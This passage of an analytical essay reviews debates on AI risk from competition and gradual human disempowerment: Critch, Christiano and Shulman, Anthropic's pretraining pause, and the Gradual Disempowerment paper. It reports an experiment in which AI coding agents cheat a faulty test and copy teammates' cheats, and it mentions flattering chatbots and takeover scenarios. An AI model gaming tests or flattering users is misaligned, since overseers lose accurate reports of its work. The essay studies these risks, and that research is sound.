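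Critch objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. He said it comes in degrees, and that rounding 0.9999 up to 1 is dangerous because 1 to the power of a million is still 1, but 0.9999 to the power of a million is not close to 1. His arithmetic is right, since the second result is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But applying it to a company assumes that each of a million decisions preserves only 99.99% of the remaining alignment, and that nobody ever corrects the accumulated error. The table shows how far alignment would fall from a starting value of 1 if someone fully restored it at regular intervals.

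| Decisions between corrections | Lowest alignment |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 0.905 |
| 10,000 | 0.368 |
| 100,000 | 0.00005 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

With these invented numbers, a board has little to fear if it steps in once every hundred decisions, but it has lost control if it steps in only once every hundred thousand. The calculation supports Critch's argument only if competition makes boards give up their checks. A well-aligned system might also correct its own errors, though Critch doubted that people could rely on this.

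Critch had another reason to expect ruthless companies to win. In his scenario, a group in one of two rival cultures comes to value efficient production above everything else. The group makes its culture richer, too gradually to alarm anyone, and the rival culture responds by letting a similar group grow. The two groups work together easily because it is simpler to agree on producing more than on protecting human values. Christiano asked for a concrete case and argued that competition should select against such sharing, since an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would lose out to American firms that charged for theirs. Critch replied that fast automated negotiators could find deals that benefit both sides. But companies that serve their owners could use the same negotiators, so Christiano's argument is stronger on this point.

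### Could aligned machines make the deal?

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a solution to the bargaining problem. Once people have AI that reliably works for its user, they can ask it to design AI that cooperates. Even systems that don't cooperate would have a reason to become cooperative if they thought their rivals might do the same. She still wanted more research on whether this would work.

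The fish farmers understood the trap they were in, but their pact still collapsed. To escape a similar trap, machines would have to do something the farmers couldn't, such as make promises that the other side can verify. Critch mentioned smart contracts, programs that carry out a deal automatically, as an early example of technology changing how people cooperate.

Carl Shulman thought governments would step in before the production web got very far. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of more than $130 trillion. A handful of governments could therefore force companies to slow down, and governments have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much weaker reasons than preventing extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders would know the race was about to kill them too.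 Critch was less confident, and put the chance of a race to the bottom between cultures that ends in human extinction this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a single system taking over the world at about 3%.

War is a harder case for Shulman's argument. Critch imagines two countries that each set up a system to detect attacks and retaliate with full force. One system malfunctions and everyone dies. Giving people the final decision doesn't help if the system misinforms them, because the policy of answering threats with threats remains. A commenter described a version in which the military AI is mostly aligned but bad at bargaining, and sincerely persuades its own side to make reckless commitments. Shulman answered that a system good enough to be given such power should be able to forecast the disaster. The commenter replied that leaders might trust it because it had done well at other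 jobs.

Shulman and Critch agreed more than their conclusions suggest. Shulman thought that reasonably good alignment would remove most of the risk, but also that competition is the main reason anyone would give poorly aligned systems much freedom. He thought the hardest bargaining would come early, among the people developing AI. If so, Kosoy's remedy might come too late, because the machines that could arrange a deal would themselves be products of the race.

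Critch expected companies to work on alignment, because they already have commercial reasons to make AI do what its users want. He therefore thought that a new researcher worried about extinction would usually do more good by working on cooperation. Christiano pointed out that the companies in Critch's story also try to control their systems, and fail. Critch expected them to stop trying too soon, releasing a system once it was reliable enough to give its owners an advantage. That is a lower standard than being safe in a world full of such systems. Commercial demand does produce some alignment. For example, OpenAI withdrew a chatbot update that flattered users within days of releasing it. But customers have much less reason to pay to protect people who aren't part of the transaction.

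### Cheating among teammates

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether AI agents behave differently when they can see one another's work. Across 17 experiments, 20,111 agents built on six frontier models received programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognised the test and returned the answer needed to pass. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

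Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw them (59 of 172) still cheated.

Vaid also placed one permanent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time. When honest agents posted warnings, the share of cheats ended at 12%. The cheating didn't last, since all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on their next problem.

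These results support Critch's claim that the structure of a group can matter more than its individual members. The same model, with the same instructions, went from rarely cheating to nearly always cheating. But the process was not fully agent-agnostic, since Claude Opus 5.5, a model made by Anthropic, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, and cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

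The experiments involved no market competition, because the agents were teammates and no rival team could take their customers or put them out of business. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, used only programming problems with one faulty test, and ran the first 14 experiments on a single OpenAI model. A test of Critch's argument would need rival teams and buyers. If the buyers paid only for code that passed every test, honest agents would earn nothing on these problems, and the experimenter could see whether the buyers switched to agents that cheat.

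### One company slows down

Anthropic's recent decisions offer a test with real competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects such as alignment.

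A model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the pause in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, while Anthropic's other research continues (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland expects that keeping this up as AI took over more of the research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

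A board can evidently slow its company down a little without waiting for rivals. That counts against the strictest reading of Critch, but it doesn't show that a company could give up its competitive position and survive. The pause may have delayed Anthropic by less than six weeks. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Amodei calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely.

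Amodei also thinks competition can help safety. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. This would be the kind of robust process Critch welcomes, although the evidence is Amodei's own account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic leads its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate.

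The companies have also run into the legal obstacle that Critch mentioned in 2021. On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Within a week, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, but say antitrust law forbids rivals from agreeing to do so. Amodei had written that such coordination would need an antitrust waiver from the government, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company wouldn't wait for one, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

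A waiver would remove only the American part of the problem. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would probably require an agreement between the United States and China, because it would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead.

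## 2025 to 2026: what happens when institutions no longer need people

The companies in Critch's story stop serving people once competition has pushed them all to automate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader argument that economies, states and cultures treat people fairly well partly because they need people to function. AI could gradually remove that need, even if no AI system seeks power and no model is far more capable than the one before.

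They apply the word alignment to institutions as well as machines, and their argument has six steps:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments shape the future, and at present they broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems aligned explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems rely on human labour and thought.
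3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of alignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence events, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

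The central idea is implicit alignment, which means that institutions serve people partly because they need them. A government that wants tax revenue has a reason to keep its people healthy, educated and at work, even if its leaders don't care about them. Alexander's coffee growers had to offer decent wages because they needed workers. Kulveit and colleagues say the influence people get from being needed is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

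That also makes its strength hard to judge. Slaveholders needed their slaves' labour and still treated them terribly. Kulveit and colleagues accept that states that depended on people have still seized property and committed genocide, and claim only that such systems eventually collapse if they fail to meet basic human needs. On the other hand, rich countries pay pensions to millions of people who no longer work. But pensioners vote, and most workers expect to grow old, so pensions don't show how a country would treat its people if it needed nobody's work.

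### Wages and spending

Using 2024 figures, Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of US GDP at about 60% and consumer spending at about 70%. The two add up to more than 100% because the first is a share of income and the second a share of spending. Because these shares are so large, companies have to attract workers and please customers, who are mostly the same people. If machines do the work, wages shrink, and so does consumer spending unless people get money some other way.

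The paper describes four pressures to adopt AI. A company that keeps people in jobs that machines do better or more cheaply loses business to its rivals. Training a person takes years, while copying a program takes only computing power. Employers must follow minimum-wage and safety laws and pay payroll taxes for human workers, but few such rules apply to AI. And if families, companies and governments expect machines to take over a profession, they invest less in training people for it, which makes people less able to compete. Competition speeds up this change but isn't its only cause, since even a monopolist would benefit from easy copying and light regulation.

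Workers might not see a warning in their pay. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse before machines can do everything. Early on, machines make some things plentiful, and the work that only people can do becomes the bottleneck, so it pays better. Later, displaced workers compete for the few tasks that remain, which pushes wages down.

A small invented economy shows both effects. It has nine machines for every worker, and a machine does as much as one worker at any task it can do. Buyers spend the same amount on every task. If machines can do a fraction *a* of the tasks, the wage is [9(1 − *a*)/*a*]<sup>*a*</sup>, where 1 is the wage before automation. The formula holds until *a* reaches 0.9, after which workers and machines are interchangeable and the wage stays at 1.

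| Tasks machines can do | Wage | Output per worker | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 25% | 2.28 | 3.04 | 75% |
| 50% | 3.00 | 6.00 | 50% |
| 75% | 2.28 | 9.12 | 25% |
| 90% | 1.00 | 10.00 | 10% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 10.00 | 10% |

When machines can do half the tasks, wages have tripled and workers have good reason to welcome the machines. When machines can do 90%, wages are back where they started, although output is ten times what it was. Labour's share of output falls from the start, so it is an earlier warning sign than wages. The timing depends heavily on how many machines there are. With 99 machines for every worker, wages would not return to their starting level until machines could do 99% of the tasks.

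Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably, perhaps in luxury, but lose their influence over the economy's direction. If people started out receiving all income, and their income then doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, they would be twice as rich but receive only 2% of the total. In absolute disempowerment, people can't reliably meet their basic needs.

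One of the paper's authors has compared what could happen to people to the situation of monkeys in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some monkeys have honest human representatives, and some own index funds. But companies and governments keep bidding for the forest or taxing it. Eventually even the monkeys with investments have to sell, and then they go broke paying rent. The author admits that the comparison is complicated, but it shows how people could become poor even as their income grew, if the price of land and energy grew faster.

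Relative disempowerment may not be bad. In a reply to Kulveit's forum post about *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Matthew Barnett pointed out that the aristocracy lost influence because of the Industrial Revolution and that people generally don't regret it. He asked whether a peaceful decline of human power could also be good from an impartial point of view. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, so the comparison works only if AI systems have interests that matter morally or use their power well.

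### States, culture and the links between them

States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials, and need at least some consent from those they govern. Citizens can strike, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government funded by taxes on AI companies, with machines as its police and soldiers, would have less to fear from strikes or refusals. Oil states are a rough comparison, since several autocracies rely on oil revenue and tax their citizens lightly. But Norway found oil and remained a democracy, so a state's source of income doesn't determine how it behaves.

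Culture has depended on people because ideas needed human minds to spread. A belief that ruins everyone who holds it tends to die out with them. If AI systems produce most of the stories, arguments and companionship, and increasingly communicate with one another, ideas could keep spreading even if they harmed people.

When people lose influence in one area, their influence in others can weaken too. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying and winning over the public. Friendlier rules then let it replace more workers. A government might want to tax the company and share the proceeds, but by then the company pays much of the government's budget, and voters may get their news and advice from its products.

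In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit complains that critics keep moving the problem from one system to another. If people lose their wages, critics say the state will redistribute money. If the state stops needing its citizens, they say democratic culture will protect them, and if culture drifts, they look to the economy or the state again. Kulveit finds each answer reasonable by itself, but thinks all these protections weaken together, for the same reason. His complaint is fair against anyone who assumes the next system will protect people, but it doesn't show that all three will fail, since a state that acts early could also strengthen the other two.

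### Could people keep control by owning the machines?

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help small groups seize power, makes the most detailed case against the economic argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of notes he admits are rough. He accepts that people will stop earning wages. But he argues that if AI systems don't earn wages either, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human and could have AI advisers invest it for them. If AI systems did earn money, governments could tax it at more than 50%. He sees no reason why competition should lead to AI systems owning property, because an owner can let an AI make as much money as possible without supervising it and still collect the profits.

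Kulveit answered that it is hard to own a share of everything when the economy is changing so fast, because today's index funds may miss tomorrow's most valuable companies. Another reply noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. That changed for Anthropic when it went public in November 2026, as the Associated Press reported. Kulveit also argued that property and taxes depend on the state to enforce them, so relying on ownership makes people depend more on a state that may no longer need them.

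Davidson replied that property already depends entirely on the state. He suggested that the state could give everyone money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income without depending on a new government payment each year. This would do a good deal to protect them from ordinary political neglect, but a government that no longer feared its citizens could still take the investments away.

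The two sides agree more about what would happen to most people than about what would happen to the elite. Davidson expects wealth and power to become very concentrated, because only a small fraction of people own much capital. But he doubts that the last few dozen powerful people would lose control too. He asks how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies could all gradually lose power while truthful AI advisers warned them. If alignment is solved, he guesses that the disempowerment of everyone is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

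Kulveit thinks this overestimates how much leaders control their institutions. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has almost no say over how much it collects or where the money goes. In his view, people at the top of a state or corporation often serve it more than they control it. A commenter objected that English kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and later drove out James II, and the French Revolution showed later monarchs what could happen if they resisted. On that reading, the history of kings looks more like a violent AI takeover than a gradual one. That history supports Kulveit's weaker claim, that formal authority can outlast real power, but not his claim that nobody would need to use force.

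They also disagree about culture. Davidson argues that people with money will decide what AI systems produce, since companies make what customers want. Kulveit replies that culture shapes what customers want. His example is the anonymous accounts, run from India and Pakistan, that influence right-wing American discussion on Twitter. Their owners have very little money, yet Kulveit says the accounts affect what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson points out that humans would own the AI systems that produced culture. He also suggests that ideas that were bad for Musk have generally reduced his power and influence, which would make such ideas less likely to spread.

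### Whom would an aligned AI serve?

Christiano's slow catastrophe comes from AI systems that pursue poor proxies. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if AI systems do what their developers intend, because developers are mostly companies and governments. Kulveit doubts that the first superhuman AI will run in someone's garage and faithfully represent that person. He argues that if the US government's AI is aligned to the government as an institution, officials could end up only approving decisions that the AI makes. If it is aligned to the president personally, in his view, the republic becomes a dictatorship, which citizens and other parts of the government would resist.

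One critic who discussed this with Kulveit finds it implausible that people in charge would give up control by mistake. Shareholders and board members want to keep their power, the critic argues, so before changing how a company was run, they would ask an AI whether the change would make them lose control. Even selfish people who can't cooperate should be able to do this. Kulveit answered that a government-supervised AI might agree that people were losing control but refuse to help them do anything about it, because the necessary reforms would break the law.

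A supporter of the paper's argument replied with a simple model. Two teams of people and AI systems compete, and only the team with more power at the end of the week survives. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B does the same, but adds that its people must stay in charge. He predicts that team A will win but its people will lose control. The critic asked why only one team could survive. The question matters because if team B can survive with somewhat less power, its people keep control and the model no longer gives the argument much support. Critch and Christiano have a similar disagreement over how much supervision costs a company.

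Personal AI representatives might not be enough either. One of the paper's authors thinks they could fail to solve collective problems, though he isn't certain. In an arms race between small states, clever AI diplomats might negotiate peace, or they might race to make threats they can't take back. He says his view depends on whether cooperation gets easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together. Carlsmith distinguishes doing the work from choosing its purpose, and representatives can do all the work for people and still lose the contest over its purpose.

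Davidson thinks the most distinctive version of the theory needs AI that is somewhat misaligned but not seeking power. He doubts AI would stay that way, since millions of superhuman AI researchers could spend years improving alignment. He then constructed a scenario in which it does. Companies in this scenario sell AI that flatters its users, people come to see the loss of human control as progress, and the few who want honest advice own less than 1% of the world's wealth. He found the scenario coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely.

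### What people could do about it

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence, for example by tracking labour's share of income, so that people can see it falling. Governments could require human decisions in important roles and tax AI revenue to support people. Faster democratic processes, better forecasting and AI delegates that represent individuals could help citizens keep up. Kulveit and colleagues also want research on how to align a whole civilisation. A country that acts alone to limit AI may fall behind others, so several of these measures would need international agreement.

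*Gradual Disempowerment* says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process it describes. Mowshowitz, who praised the paper in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, doesn't know of a good solution either and thinks all the known options seem horrible. Davidson is less worried, because a gradual problem gives people time to study it as it develops, with much better tools than they have now. He would rather work first on sudden takeovers and coups. He also thinks it could be a grave mistake to keep decisions away from AI that really is aligned, because people are often selfish and incompetent. Waiting makes sense if people can still act when the evidence arrives, but they will lose that ability if the paper is right.

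### Where things stood in late 2026

Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026). This shows that a machine does most of the company's coding, but not that the company needs its engineers less or that they have lost their say over what it builds. In the invented economy above, wages are highest when machines can do about half of the tasks. Labour's share of a country's income would be a better test, although it can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

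Consumers are handing over some of their choices too. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026) uses the new digital assistants from Meta, Google and OpenAI to introduce gradual disempowerment to a general audience. An owner keeps their influence if the assistant buys the groceries they would want, but disempowerment becomes a concern when it favours its maker's interests and the owner can't tell.

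People have noticed some of AI's effects and are resisting them. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community and 77% worried that data centres would raise electricity costs. This is weak evidence against the idea that people would go along without objecting, though an electricity bill is much easier to notice than a loss of influence.

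In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about how much authority people should hand over to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely give authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI, but that in many cases they should stay in charge even if they decided worse. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

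Amodei said it was absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro, Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. The distinction answers the charge that Amodei wants machines to rule, but it doesn't address the argument made by Kulveit and colleagues. Implicit alignment depends on institutions needing people to do these tasks. If AI completes nearly all of them, people may still hold every office and vote in every election, while the institutions they govern have much less reason to serve them.

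Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had said in a lecture at Harvard a month earlier that people in the industry share an expectation that machines will replace humans as the main force in society (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He said they hold this view because they think the change is inevitable, not because they think it is good, and he urged his audience to reject it. He later adapted the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026).

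These opinions about the future aren't evidence that people are already losing control. But in one of the remarks Mills collected, Amodei gives competition as a reason to hand over decisions. He said in February that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. He has also accused unnamed rivals of praising human control for commercial and political advantage without substantially changing what they build. He said all the companies are making products that automate increasingly complex work.
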